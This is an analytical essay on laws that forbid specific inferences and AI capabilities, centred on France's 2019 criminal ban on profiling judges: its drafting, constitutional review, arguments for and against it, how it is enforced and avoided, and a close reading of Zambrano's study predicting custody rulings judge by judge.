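# Outlawing specific AI inferences, and whether bans on AI capabilities can be enforced

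## What a law against an inference forbids

Some laws forbid people to work out a particular thing, whatever tool they use. In France it has been a crime since March 2019 to use judges' names to analyse or predict their decisions. The European Union's AI Act bars systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety uses, and several countries have made it an offence to generate sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators now face a related problem with AI models themselves, some of which may be able to help with a cyberattack or with making a biological weapon. Proposed rules would keep such abilities out of the models. Whether the older laws offer any guidance, and how much, depends first on exactly what each one forbids.

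An *inference* is a conclusion about a person or thing that someone derives from data but that does not appear in the data. For example, someone could infer from a judge's rulings in a court archive that the judge leans towards fathers in custody disputes. (AI engineers also use "inference" more broadly, for any run of a trained model.) An *inference ban* is a law against deriving, publishing or using one kind of inference.

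### One forecast and five places to intervene

In *The Judge Variable*, Guillaume Zambrano (2025) came very close to building a program that forecasts how a particular judge will rule. Zambrano collected 10,306 cases from the French courts of appeal about where children should live after their parents separate. These contained 18,937 rulings, because a case can produce a separate ruling for each child. Judges have unusual freedom in these cases because the Civil Code lists factors they may consider but assigns them no weights. Zambrano used a general language model, Meta's Llama 3.3, to extract about thirty facts from each decision, such as what each parent had asked for, whether there was a history of abuse and who lived near the school. He then trained ordinary statistical classifiers to predict from those facts whether the court would choose the mother's home, the father's home or shared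 residence. He trained thirteen of these models on the rulings of one presiding judge each, and a fourteenth on 11,975 rulings by many judges.

The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.85%, against 82.63% for the model that ignored who was judging, even though that model learned from 15 to 39 times as many rulings. F1 combines how often a model is right when it names an outcome with how many of the true cases of that outcome it catches. The size of the gap warrants some caution. Mothers won 67.3% of the rulings, so a program that always answered "mother" would be right about two times in three. Zambrano also held back a fifth of each judge's rulings for testing, which leaves only about sixty test rulings for the judge with the fewest, and the top score among thirteen small tests is probably partly due to luck. Still, Zambrano reports that the single-judge models consistently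 did better, and that what they learned about one judge did not transfer to another.

Zambrano replaced the judges' names with codes to comply with French law. With the names restored, the result would be a forecast about a named judge, which a company could sell and a lawyer could use to steer a case towards a friendlier court. A law can act at five points between the archive and that lawyer.

A law can use an *input restriction*, which withholds the data an inference needs. French courts already remove the names of private individuals from rulings before releasing them, as the textbook *Les institutions judiciaires* explains. In 2026 the Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, adopted a bill that would have hidden the names of judges, prosecutors and court clerks as well. The lower house voted in June to delete that provision. Houlié (2026), in *Amendement N°6*, argued that without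 the names rulings would be harder to understand and analyse. Josserand, Allisio and colleagues (2026), in *Amendement N°387*, objected that judges exercise personal discretion in the name of the French people and must therefore be identifiable. Both objections point to the weakness of an input restriction, which is that it affects every reader of the archive, including the great majority who have no interest in forecasting.

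A law can also regulate the model. The EU's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Such a threshold is close to useless for stopping people from predicting how judges will rule, because each classifier in Zambrano's study learned from only a few hundred rows of data, which an ordinary laptop can handle.

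The French statute of 2019 acts mainly on the third point, the prediction itself. Someone who profiles a named judge breaks it even if they keep the result private. The fourth point is publication. French election law, for example, forbids publishing a new poll on the eve of a national vote but allows pollsters to take one. The last point is use. In July 2026 France's constitutional court struck out a provision that would have let police use consumer DNA tests to solve cold cases, as LCP's *Justice criminelle* (2026) reported. The ruling blocked that use by police, but the tests still exist and their owners can read them.

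The stage at which a law acts determines whom it binds. A rule withholding data binds court clerks, a rule on prediction binds anyone with a spreadsheet, and a rule on publication binds publishers, who are few and easy to watch. The earlier a law acts, the more harmless activity it stops, but a law that acts late applies only after someone already has the forbidden knowledge.

### Why a capability is harder to forbid than an act

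Besides inferences, laws of this kind cover output classes, uses and capabilities. An *output class* is a kind of result defined by its content, such as sexual images of real people, and a law can ban such results no matter how someone produced them. A *use* is what someone does with a result, such as choosing a court or refusing to hire a person. A *capability* is what a model can do if someone tries to make it do it, whether or not anyone has tried.

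In the case of the custody program, a legislator could forbid anyone to forecast Judge Durand's rulings (an inference), forbid tables that rank judges by name (an output class), or forbid lawyers to use a forecast to choose a court (a use). Each of these rules covers something a person does at a particular time. A *capability ban* would instead require that no model be able to forecast Judge Durand's rulings, or that nobody build or release a model that can. Such a ban can be breached without any event taking place, because a capability is a disposition, like fragility. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, and a model may be able to forecast Judge Durand's rulings even if nobody has ever asked it to.

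This makes it easier to prove that a capability is present than that it is absent. One successful forecast shows that it is present. To show that it is absent, a developer would have to establish that no wording of the request, added tool or further training would bring it out, and nobody can try them all. A workable capability ban therefore has to specify how hard testers must try, what means they must use and what counts as success. Always answering "mother" would be correct for 58.1% to 75.2% of rulings, depending on which of Zambrano's thirteen judges made them, but hardly anyone would say that a program that does this can predict judges. The drafter of a capability ban has to decide beforehand where to set the threshold between those rates and 92.85%, whereas a ban on the act of profiling can leave such a question to a court with a concrete case in front of it.

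The trouble grows with a *general-purpose model*, an AI model that performs many tasks, most of which its maker did not choose in advance. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) tests whether language models can predict a judge's decision from a profile of the judge's past opinions. The profile scores each opinion −1, 0 or +1 on fourteen questions about legal reasoning and, in the standard version, averages the scores. It omits the judge's name and the side the judge took, because a model might otherwise answer using information about the judge from its training. The experiment therefore had to allow for the possibility that general training had given the model some ability to profile judges.

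A forecasting method also doesn't have to look like one. *DRAssist* (2025), a paper on software for settling disputes, describes earlier work by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo that correctly predicted 83% of the individual votes of US Supreme Court justices without using the text of the cases. Their algorithm sorts justices and cases into groups and looks up how each group of justices has voted on each group of cases. It needs the other eight votes in the same case, so it fills in a missing vote more than it forecasts a future one. Finding groups in a table of votes is a very general technique, and a ban on every tool that can do it would cover a good part of statistics. Even in Zambrano's program, it is hard to say which part has the capability, since the language model only extracted facts and the classifiers could not process text. Difficulties like these are one reason legislators often regulate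 a measurable stand-in, such as the amount of computation used in training.

### Purpose and effect

Laws against inferences also differ in whether they cover the purpose of an act or its effect. The French statute covers both. Its wording, set out in an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, bars anyone from reusing the identity data of judges and clerks with the purpose or effect ("pour objet ou pour effet") of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices.

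If the law covered only purpose, a prosecutor would need evidence of the defendant's aims, such as internal emails or a sales brochure, and the defendant could often claim a more respectable aim. Zambrano's declared aim was to test an old dispute in legal theory between formalists, who hold that rules and facts settle a case, and realists, who hold that the judge matters too. A scholar with that aim could at least argue that the profiles were a means to something else. But the law also covers effect, so the argument fails if the work has in fact compared identifiable judges.

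Effects are easier to prove than intent, because the product itself is the evidence. But a rule based on effects also covers people who didn't intend them. Suppose a legal publisher puts damages awards into a table so that lawyers can estimate what a claim is worth, and leaves in a column with the judge's name. A reader can then sort the table by judge with one click. It is unclear whether the publisher has already produced a comparison of judges or whether that happens only when a reader clicks. If the possibility alone counts as an effect, the rule becomes something like a capability ban, and any searchable archive with names in it might violate it.

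### What makes a ban enforceable

People tend to say that a ban "can't be enforced" as though that were a single property. It covers four separate questions:

- Can anyone see the breach? A published ranking of judges is visible to all, while a forecast that a law firm runs on its own computers leaves no trace outside the building.
- Can a prosecutor prove it? A lawyer who advises a client to avoid a certain court may have used a forbidden model, or may simply have appeared there for twenty years.
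- Can the authorities attribute it to someone? The archive, the language model, the software and the legal advice may come from four different organisations.
- Can a court punish that person or company? A supplier abroad with no assets in the country may be out of reach even when the facts are plain.

A breach goes unpunished if enforcement fails at any step, so the chance of punishment is the product of the chances of success at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that the authorities notice one breach in ten, can prove half of those they notice, can attribute 40% of those they can prove, and can punish half of the culprits they identify. The overall chance of punishment is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 1%, even though none of the four figures is absurdly low.

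Whether 1% is enough depends on the penalty and on what the offender stands to gain. The standard treatment is by the economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968. Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility than the other things he could do with his time and resources. Let *Y* be the income from the offence, *f* the money equivalent of the punishment and *p* the probability of conviction. The expected utility of offending is then

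*p* · U(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · U(*Y*).

For someone indifferent to risk, who cares only about the average result, this reduces to *Y* − *pf*. If the lawful alternative brings in *W*, the gain from breaking the law is *g* = *Y* − *W*, and the rule deters when

*p* × *f* > *g*.

French law punishes the profiling of judges with up to five years in prison and a fine of up to 300,000 euros. If the chance of having to pay the full fine is 1%, its expected cost is 0.01 × 300,000 = 3,000 euros. The fine alone would not deter anyone who expects to make more than that, and a company selling forecasts to law firms would expect to make much more. To deter a gain of 50,000 euros, the state would have to raise the chance of punishment to about 17% or the fine to 5 million euros.

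The risk of prison adds to the expected cost of breaking the law, though less than one might think. Becker converts a prison sentence into money by adding the prisoner's lost earnings to the value they place on lost freedom and consumption, so the same sentence costs more for people who earn more. A lawyer who earns 100,000 euros a year would lose about 500,000 euros in earnings over five years. A 1% chance of that sentence adds another 5,000 euros to the expected cost, not counting the value of lost freedom.

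Doubling either the chance of punishment or the penalty raises the expected fine from 3,000 to 6,000 euros. Becker noted a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity, and showed that in his model this holds only for offenders who like risk. The studies he cites of seven serious crimes in the United States mostly found that offenders did respond more to the chance. Those studies covered offences such as robbery and burglary, so applying the finding to software firms is a guess. Becker also observed that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the penalty is severe. This is a more practical reason to distrust very heavy penalties for rarely detected offences, since they could further reduce the low chance of punishment they were meant to make up for.

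The short inequality leaves out several things that may matter more than the fine. A company's reputation suffers as soon as a breach becomes public, whether or not a conviction follows. In the illustration above, the chance that the authorities notice a breach is 10%, ten times the chance of punishment. If being noticed would cost a legal publisher a contract worth 400,000 euros, the expected loss from that alone would be 40,000 euros, against 3,000 for the fine. The inequality also omits the loss of a professional licence, which would deprive a lawyer expelled from the bar of a whole career's income. Becker's fuller model can include this loss, since he counts restrictions on a person's occupation among the punishments.

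The model also accounts for willingness to obey the law, which he includes in a catch-all variable alongside *p* and *f*. Many people and most established firms follow a rule because it is the rule, without estimating their chance of being caught. Zambrano, for example, went to considerable trouble for an academic study, splitting every decision into separate parts to keep the judges' real names apart from the outcomes. A ban with a 1% chance of punishment may therefore work quite well on universities and large legal publishers, but hardly at all on someone with no licence or reputation to lose.

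## The French ban on profiling judges

The French ban grew out of the law for a Digital Republic, which parliament passed in October 2016, partly to open up the courts. The law gave the public free online access to court rulings, in a form that anyone could download and reuse. French courts issue several million rulings a year, and until then the official website had carried mostly those of the highest courts. The law required respect for the privacy of the people a ruling concerned, but it had no provision about the judges who made the ruling.

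In the same year Michaël Benesty, a lawyer and machine-learning specialist, and Anthony Sypniewski built SupraLegem, a free website for searching the rulings of the administrative courts, which hear disputes between people and the state. Their software tagged each ruling with details such as the court, the topic and the winner. Benesty, who blogs as pommedeterresautee, wrote in *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33* that they wanted to find tax rulings pointing in a particular direction and had no interest in scoring judges. But users could also compare judges on the site. In the Verfassungsblog post *France Criminalises Research on Judges* (2019), the legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen reported that some judges rejected almost all asylum requests while others rejected very few. They found the evidence of bias compelling because the samples were large and the cases had been assigned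 to judges at random. But they gave no figures, and they thanked Benesty for checking their facts, so their account partly reflects his.

By their account, the judges received the analysis before publication and didn't comment on it. Once the website was up, lower-court judges flooded Benesty with emails, and the administrative judges' union published several critical articles.

### A mission that could not agree

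In May 2017 the justice minister asked Loïc Cadiet, a law professor, to lead a group on how to put the 2016 law into practice. The group heard from judges' unions, publishers, researchers and start-ups, and its report was published in November as the Ministère de la Justice's *L'open data des décisions de justice* (2017). The members agreed on twenty recommendations, but not on whether to leave judges' names in the published rulings. They set out both sides and made no recommendation on that question.

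The unions were just as divided. The Union syndicale des magistrats (USM), the largest union in the ordinary civil and criminal courts, wanted judges' names removed. It feared that lawyers, the media, judges' superiors and even the government would use comparisons to put pressure on judges, and it cited SupraLegem as a warning. The USMA, a union of administrative judges, agreed and complained that statistics on foreigners' cases stigmatised its members. According to pommedeterresautee, another union of administrative judges, the SJA, raised SupraLegem at the start of its hearing and predicted that people would label judges as "for" or "against" foreigners. The Syndicat de la magistrature took the opposite view. Its representatives told the mission that judges must not hide, and that the way to protect them from pressure was to make the appointment of judges and the allocation of cases more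 independent.

The heads of the two court systems disagreed too. The first president of the Cour de cassation, the highest ordinary court, held that judges who rule in the name of the French people cannot keep their own names secret from them. The vice-president of the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, replied that in the French view a ruling transcends the judge who made it.

Benesty himself sided with those urging caution. He told the mission that the names had no technical use and only exposed judges to pressure, and that colleagues within a court could be allowed to know each other's positions but outsiders should not. He was surely right that names have no technical use in searching tax rulings, but the claim now looks doubtful for forecasting, since Zambrano's custody models did better when each was trained on a single judge's decisions.

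One expert, Yannick Meneceur, argued for precaution because a state that withholds names can release them later but can't call them back once they are on the internet. Parliament eventually chose to publish judges' names by default. In 2018 the Sénat voted for a text that would have prevented any re-identification of judges, as the Union syndicale des magistrats (2025) recalled in a note to a later working group. The law committee of the Assemblée nationale restored the government's plan, under which the courts hide the names of parties and third parties, but hide a judge's name only if publishing it would endanger someone's safety or privacy. An amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale would have kept the names visible but forbidden any reuse of them.

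The governing party proposed a compromise in November 2018. In *Amendement No 1425*, Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018) left the names in the archive but made certain uses of them a crime. They wanted to stop people from ranking judges, for instance by saying that one is more repressive than another or sides more often with women than with men. The Assemblée adopted the amendment, and with one small change it became part of Article 33 of the justice reform law of 23 March 2019. The same sentence now appears in article L. 111-13 of the code of judicial organisation, which covers the ordinary courts, and in article L. 10 of the code of administrative justice.

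### The text, phrase by phrase

Article 33 forbids reusing the identity data of "magistrats" and members of court registries with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices. Almost every phrase makes the ban wider than its drafters' examples required.

A "magistrat" in French is a judge or a prosecutor, so the ban also covers a table of how severely named prosecutors charge suspects. The amendment had protected registry civil servants. The final law protects "members of the registry", which is broad enough to include the clerks of the commercial courts, who are not civil servants. It is less clear whether the lay judges of the employment tribunals count as "magistrats", though the mission's report calls them non-professional magistrats. The ban clearly does not cover lawyers, so a client may still look up a lawyer's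 record. In May 2017 the Cour de cassation had allowed private websites to compare and rate lawyers, and *Profiling of judges* (Shefet, 2020) described a subscription service, Doctrine, that offered statistics on lawyers by name.

The law doesn't define "identity data". The term certainly covers a name, but anyone who wants to be sure of complying has to guess what else it covers. A code that stands for a judge may conceal the judge's identity from outsiders but not from whoever holds the key. In a small court, a code may not conceal the judge's identity even without a key, as the USM pointed out in 2017 when it opposed replacing names with numbers.

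The word "reuse" limits the offence to data that someone else has already released. In the ruling discussed below, the constitutional court described the data as those in rulings that the state makes available to the public electronically. On that description, a person who sits in the public gallery and notes down what each judge does is not reusing data. The position of someone who works from paper copies is less clear, because the registry normally leaves the judges' names in the copies it supplies.

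The phrase "purpose or effect" had already appeared in 2015, when the data protection authority and three other public bodies warned people who reuse official data not to do so with the purpose or effect of re-identifying anyone. It is easy to tell whether someone has been re-identified, but whether a table has the effect of "analysing" a judge's practice is much more a matter of opinion.

This is mainly because of the four verbs. Comparing requires at least two judges, or one judge and an average. Predicting means making a statement about future rulings, and evaluating means passing judgement, such as calling a judge lenient. Analysing requires none of these. A neutral description of how one judge reasons about damages is an analysis, so "analyse" covers nearly everything the other three verbs do and much more.

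Because of the words "real or supposed", a defendant can't avoid liability by proving that the profile is accurate, or by showing that it is so poor that it reveals nothing about how the judge works. In many defamation cases, by contrast, proving accuracy is a defence.

The maximum penalties of five years in prison and a fine of 300,000 euros come from article 226-18 of the penal code, which punishes the collection of personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means. Articles 226-24 and 226-31 add further penalties. (Shefet gives the maximum as three years, but McCann FitzGerald's *France Bans Analytics of Judges' Decisions*, a law firm's summary of the enacted law, confirms five.) This is an odd choice of offense, because a person who profiles judges has usually collected the data lawfully, from the state's own website. Companies face up to five times the fine, or 1.5 million euros.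 With the 1% chance of punishment assumed earlier, that raises the expected fine from 3,000 to 15,000 euros, which is still not much for a legal publisher. The data protection authority can also impose its own sanctions.

### Which cases fall inside

The drafters had in mind companies that sell rankings of named judges by severity, and selling such a ranking breaks the law under any interpretation of it.

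Article 33 contains no exemption for research, so an academic who publishes the same table also violates its wording. The academic's best defence is to remove the names, as Zambrano did. Otherwise they would have to rely on European data protection law, which requires member states to reconcile privacy with academic and journalistic expression. A court might therefore read the French offence narrowly, but few researchers will want to risk prosecution to find out.

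The offence could also apply to a newspaper reporter who searches the online archive for Judge Durand, reads forty rulings and writes that the judge sent the defendant to prison in thirty of them. The reporter used no software beyond a search box, but the wording of the ban does not require any. If the reporter had counted the same forty cases from the press bench, the offence would probably not apply, because the identity data would not have come from the archive, even though the article and its effect on the judge would be the same.

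The same distinction applies to a lawyer's private notes. A spreadsheet of Judge Durand's last 300 rulings reuses published data, even if nobody else ever sees it, but a note that "Durand hates late filings", written after twenty years of hearings, does not.

It is less clear whether the ban covers a request that a judge step down for bias. A reader who signed as John pointed out in a comment on the Verfassungsblog article that a reasoned request can hardly avoid analysing the judge's behaviour. Many requests would still be safe, because they rest on something like a family tie or a remark in court. But a litigant who wants to show a pattern has to compare the judge's past rulings with something, and, read literally, the law makes it a crime to assemble that evidence. People who wanted the names hidden had warned the mission of mass requests of this kind, so the law's effect on them is not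 entirely an accident.

With a chatbot, it's difficult to say who has reused the data. If a user asks whether Judge Durand is strict and the chatbot uses published rulings to answer that he tends to be, that answer is an evaluation of a named judge. The user requested it, the company running the chatbot provided it, and another firm may have supplied the archive of rulings. The word "effect" in the ban seems to cover a company that never planned to profile anyone. But French criminal law generally requires intent for an offence of this rank, so a prosecutor would probably have to show that the company at least knew its product gave such answers.

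### What the Conseil constitutionnel decided

Before the law took effect, members of both houses challenged parts of it before the Conseil constitutionnel, which ruled in *Décision n° 2019-778 DC du 21 mars 2019* (2019). Only one group of deputies challenged the ban on profiling. They argued that knowing how judges decide would put litigants on a more equal footing, and that the ban therefore violated equality before the law and the right to a fair trial.

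The court dealt with this in three short paragraphs. It found that parliament had wanted to prevent people from using personal data to profile judges from their rulings, because this could lead to pressure on judges or to strategies for choosing a court, and so distort the working of justice. It therefore concluded that the ban made no unjustified distinction between litigants and did not upset the balance between the parties.

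This is a weak answer to the deputies, but there is a decent argument behind it. A ban treats all litigants alike, while a market in forecasts would favour those who could pay. The association of chief prosecutors had warned the mission of a "grand marché du droit" (a great market in law) that would be thoroughly unequal. The argument's weakness is that litigants are already unequal without any software. A large firm that appears before the same judges every week knows their habits, unlike a person with one case in a lifetime. Cheap public statistics might have narrowed that gap.

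The court gave no reasoned answer on whether the ban violates free expression, or on whether five years in prison is a proportionate penalty for compiling a table of judges' decisions. The deputies raised free expression only against another part of Article 33, on copies of rulings, and the court expressly found that this part did not violate the freedoms of opinion, expression and communication. On profiling, it used only the stock phrase that the text offended no other constitutional requirement. It also approved only the first sentence of each provision, which contains the ban, and did not examine the sentence that sets the penalties.

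The court also did not narrow the text. It can approve a law on condition that the law is read in a certain way, and it did this in the same decision for a rule on settling small claims, but it attached no such condition to the ban on profiling. It described the ban as aimed at profiling through data processing, which helps a defendant, but that only describes what parliament wanted.

### The case for the ban

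The judges' first worry was that profiling would put pressure on them. In its 2025 note, the Union syndicale des magistrats gave the example of a presiding judge who gains a reputation for being lax or severe, although three judges decided the cases together and the other two changed at almost every hearing. According to Langford and Madsen, French judges also argued that statistics that name judges push each of them towards the average. A judge who knows she is at the top of a published list may well decide the next case with the list in mind, which would be wrong even if it brought her rulings closer to everyone else's.

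The Syndicat de la magistrature replied that people attacked judges long before open data, and that better protection of judges' independence would deal with the cause. This is a good answer to threats and insults, but it does less about the subtler pressure to rule as the average judge does, which affects even a judge whose job is secure.

Some of the evidence for the ban supports hiding judges' names, which the union still wants and the Sénat's 2026 bill proposed, rather than forbidding analysis. The 2025 note describes a judge whom another parent confronted at the school gate over an acquittal, and a second whom someone criticized on holiday for her rulings on foreigners. Neither confrontation required a statistical profile, because a name and one ruling were enough.

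The second worry was that people would pick their judge. The chief prosecutors told the mission that people-smugglers were already planning operations around which judge was on duty to decide on detention, and that algorithms would let others do this on a much larger scale. The clerks of the commercial courts thought the risk especially high for companies. Critics reply that choosing a judge helps only when judges differ, and that forbidding people to measure those differences does not remove them. Supporters of the ban answered that the courts could study the differences internally, using databases that keep the names. That would work if the courts did study and correct them, but outsiders cannot check, and the judges' response to SupraLegem was not encouraging.

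France had already made a similar choice for doctors. When it opened its health data in 2016, it withheld most of the information that would have revealed how individual doctors work, because doctors strongly objected. It published judges' names, however, and then forbade people to draw conclusions from them.

The third argument, that statistics on judges mislead, is easy to underestimate. If 100 judges all thought exactly alike and granted 30% of requests, their records would still differ by chance. With 20 rulings each in the archive, three or four judges would have granted two requests or fewer, and one or two would have granted eleven or more. A ranking would then show the most generous judge granting requests more than five times as often as the harshest. With 500 rulings each, these differences would mostly disappear, and nearly all the judges would have grant rates between 26% and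 34%.

Few judges will have 500 comparable rulings. Case Law Analytics, a company that models court decisions, told the mission that a search of the rulings then online returned few or no results once the user specified more than five to ten features of a case. French rulings also include no dissents, and deliberations are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how a member of a three-judge panel voted.

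These objections to bad rankings are serious, but they are weakest in the cases that started the dispute. Judges often sit alone in foreigners' cases, and if Langford and Madsen are right, SupraLegem's samples were large and the allocation was random. The ban also doesn't distinguish good statistics from bad. The national bar council argued to the mission that unreliable ratings of judges would circulate anyway, and that the public needed rulings that named the judges to check those ratings. To show that a newspaper's ranking of judges is pure noise, a statistician would have to reanalyse the same named judges, and would arguably commit the same offence under Article 33.

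### The case against it

Langford and Madsen wrote the best-known criticism of the law. They described France as the first country to ban research on how individual judges behave, and argued that the ban violates freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. A state that restricts expression must show that the restriction has a legitimate aim and is necessary and proportionate. They accepted that France could argue its aim was legitimate, since in *Prager v. Austria* the European Court of Human Rights accepted that states may protect judges against destructive and essentially unfounded attacks. But they doubted that it was, because a law that hides how judges decide may weaken the authority of the courts. Their main objection was that the ban is disproportionate, because it covers all research on individual judges, however careful, and carries a severe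 penalty.

Defenders of the law can point out that it still lets anyone say a ruling is wrong or publish figures for a whole court. Langford and Madsen noted that France has a tradition in which the court speaks as a single institution, and on that view the individual judge is not a proper subject of public debate. This tradition explains why French judges took such offence at the website. It is a less convincing reason for the threat of prison, especially when the judge sits alone and the losing party knows who made the decision.

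Langford and Madsen's second objection concerns academic freedom. Scholars in the United States have studied the behaviour of individual judges since the 1940s, and researchers from Norway to Spain have more recently found systematic differences between judges. Much ordinary legal scholarship also attributes doctrines to particular judges, as when American lawyers speak of the "Warren Court". Langford and Madsen argued that if "analyse" has its usual meaning, the law comes close to making such scholarship a crime too.

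The usual reply, that scholars can replace the names with codes, is mostly true for large statistical studies, as Zambrano's work shows. But codes make it harder for other researchers to check the results, and no one can link a judge's rulings to the judge's earlier career without knowing who the judge is. Codes don't help at all with a study of one influential judge's ideas.

The hardest objection to answer is that the ban is vague. The European court requires a law that restricts expression to be clear enough for people to foresee how it will apply. Langford and Madsen asked what it now takes to anonymise a judge safely, and whether their own studies of French judges on international courts could get them arrested on a visit to France. They are probably safe under the Conseil constitutionnel's description of the ban, because the French archive does not include the rulings of international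 courts. But they would be relying on a phrase in one paragraph of a decision about something else. Their worry had some basis, because one of them had already been threatened with defamation proceedings for publishing an index of arbitrators who also worked as lawyers.

A narrower offence would have met most of the judges' concerns. Parliament could have banned publishing or selling rankings of named judges, with exemptions for research, journalism and evidence in court. Private forecasts would have remained legal, even if a firm used one to choose a court, but the police were unlikely to find these anyway. The actual law applies to scholars and reporters as fully as to companies, although scholars and reporters are the most likely to obey it.

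In the United States, companies openly sell this kind of analysis. A Dutch expert, Marc van Opijnen, told the mission that some American lawyers pay companies a great deal to learn which judge gives them the best chance of winning. Members of the public can rate judges on a website called The Robing Room, which, as Shefet noted, relies on users' comments and does no analysis of its own. French judges attribute the difference between the two countries to the fact that many American judges are elected and have to answer to voters. That can't be the whole reason, because American federal judges are appointed for life and lawyers study them just as closely. Federal judges sign their opinions and publish their dissents, so a lawyer can often learn how a particular judge thinks by reading what the judge wrote.

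## How the French ban has been obeyed, avoided and enforced

Nobody appears to have been prosecuted for profiling a French judge. The main evidence is the Ministère de la Justice's *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025). The minister had asked the working group that wrote it, chaired by the retired Cour de cassation judge Daniel Ludet, whether the existing rules on judges' names still worked. The group heard more than 60 people and learned of no prosecution in the six years since the ban took effect. Some of these people would probably have known of one, since they included senior officials from the ministry's criminal affairs department and representatives of the public prosecutors, as well as judges' unions, lawyers, legal publishers and legal technology companies.

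Ludet's group could have missed a minor case in a provincial court, because hearings are not a search of court records. The evidence on the data protection authority, the CNIL, is even weaker. The group mentioned the CNIL's power to impose sanctions and reported no use of it against anyone who profiled judges, but the CNIL is not on the list of those the group heard.

### What the silence means

A lack of prosecutions can mean that people obeyed the law or that nobody caught them. If prosecutors bring charges over one breach in a hundred, the chance that *n* breaches lead to no prosecutions is 0.99 to the power *n*, which is about 60% for 50 breaches and 5% for 300. If they act on only one breach in a thousand, 3,000 breaches still have a 5% chance of leading to no prosecutions. Six years without a prosecution could therefore mean almost no profiling or a great deal of it.

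Other evidence suggests that companies have obeyed the ban. Ludet's group found that publishers and legal technology companies were refraining from profiling judges. Companies would say that to a ministry in any case, but they also told the group that removing judges' names from the archive would not affect their business. A company that was quietly selling profiles would have had a strong reason to object. The publishers were also willing to ask for data they did want. Some asked for the names of the parties, which the courts already remove, because without them they can no longer link successive rulings in the same dispute.

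The group wrote that profiling of judges continues among lawyers, confidentially and unofficially, partly to help people choose a court. It gave no example and no estimate of how often this happens. Its definition of profiling was also very broad. It said profiling starts with simple queries on search engines, but a lawyer who looks up tomorrow's judge may only want to know how long he has been in the job. Still, the lawyers' representatives mostly wanted judges' names to stay. They said they needed full data to prepare a defence, and the bar of the highest courts added that a lawyer who wants to challenge a judge for bias has to know the judge's career. Lawyers probably could not use a judge's name for either purpose without forming some view of how the judge works.

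Ludet's group did not think tougher enforcement would help. It found that nobody really checks whether people comply, and that checking would be difficult. It called scoring judges technologically trivial, and worried that operators abroad might profile French judges to destabilise the courts. The ban therefore works mainly on companies that sell openly in France, which would probably have obeyed a much milder law.

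### Courts in place of judges

One French legal analytics company said it would analyse courts instead of individual judges. This is *avoidance*, which means reaching the forbidden result, or something close to it, by a lawful route. A law firm that kept a secret ranking of judges would be engaged in *evasion*, which means breaking the law and hiding it. A client can use a table of average awards by court to estimate roughly what a claim is worth. The table names no judges, and for a court with twenty of them, it reveals very little about any one judge.

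In a small court it can say nearly everything. If a court has only one judge for family cases, the court's figures on custody are that judge's figures, and the name is no secret to anyone who has been there. With several judges, the amount a court's figure reveals depends on how the work is shared. Suppose that a court places children with their mothers in a proportion *c* of its rulings, and that Judge Durand makes a share *s* of those rulings. His own rate *d* and his colleagues' rate *o* must satisfy

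*c* = *s* · *d* + (1 − *s*) · *o*.

An outsider does not know *o*, but it must be between 0 and 1, so Durand's rate must be between (*c* − (1 − *s*)) / *s* and *c* / *s*. If the court's rate is 60% and Durand makes 97% of the rulings, his own rate is between 58.8% and 61.9%. If he makes 77% of them, the range widens to between 48% and 78%. If he makes 25% of them, his rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, based on the court's rate alone.

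Zambrano collected custody rulings from the 36 courts of appeal. At five of these courts, a single presiding judge accounted for between 77% and 97% of the rulings. His collection has gaps, and a presiding judge on a panel can be outvoted, so these shares may overstate one person's influence. But appeal courts are large by French standards, and one judge's influence is presumably greater in small courts of first instance.

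Comparing a court's figures for different years reveals more about individual judges. If Durand leaves in 2022 and one colleague takes over his cases, anyone who compares the figures for 2021 and 2023 is comparing the two judges.

It is unclear whether such a table is legal. The ban forbids reusing judges' identity data, and a company that never processes a name can argue that it has reused none. A prosecutor could reply that a court, a type of case and a date amount to identity data when only one judge fits them. A cautious company could borrow a rule from official statistics, where agencies often withhold an industry's figure if one firm dominates it. For instance, it could publish a court's figure only if no judge made more than half the rulings, which would remove all five of the courts above. But the company would have to count each judge's rulings by name to apply this rule, and a lawyer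 might advise that the count is itself an analysis of judges.

### What a judge's name adds to a forecast

Forecasters who obey the ban must work without the judge's identity, which makes their forecasts less accurate. A closer look at Zambrano's figures suggests that the loss is much smaller than the gap of about ten points between the F1 score of his best single-judge model (92.85%) and that of the model that pooled other judges' rulings (82.63%).

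The score needs a more exact definition first. For each outcome, *precision* (*P*) is the share of the model's predictions of that outcome that were right, and *recall* (*R*) is the share of the actual cases that it caught. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Zambrano calculated this separately for mother, father and shared residence and took the unweighted average, so that a rare outcome counts as much as a common one. This stops a model from scoring well by always predicting "mother", but it also makes the result depend heavily on a few rulings.

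The model with the record score was tested on 63 rulings, of which 41 went to the mother, 15 to the father and 7 to shared residence. It made three mistakes, each time predicting shared residence where the court had chosen the mother. Its F1 scores were 96.2% for mothers, 100% for fathers and 82.4% for shared residence, an average of 92.85%. The seven shared-residence rulings therefore determine a large part of the result. In a second run, Zambrano changed the mix of outcomes in the training data, and the same judge's model made six mistakes and scored 86.54%. The pooled model scored higher on the same 63 rulings, at 88.59%.

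The pooled model's 82.63% can't be fairly compared with the 92.85%, because it comes from a different algorithm, a different run and 2,376 rulings by other judges. Zambrano also made a fair comparison by testing both models on the same judge's rulings. He used three standard algorithms: random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees; XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors; and support vector classifiers, which fit boundaries between the outcomes. The judge's own model scored higher than the pooled model for all thirteen judges with random forests, and for nine of the thirteen with each of the other two algorithms. The average gap was 5.3 points for random forests, about 3 for XGBoost and 5.8 for support vector classifiers.

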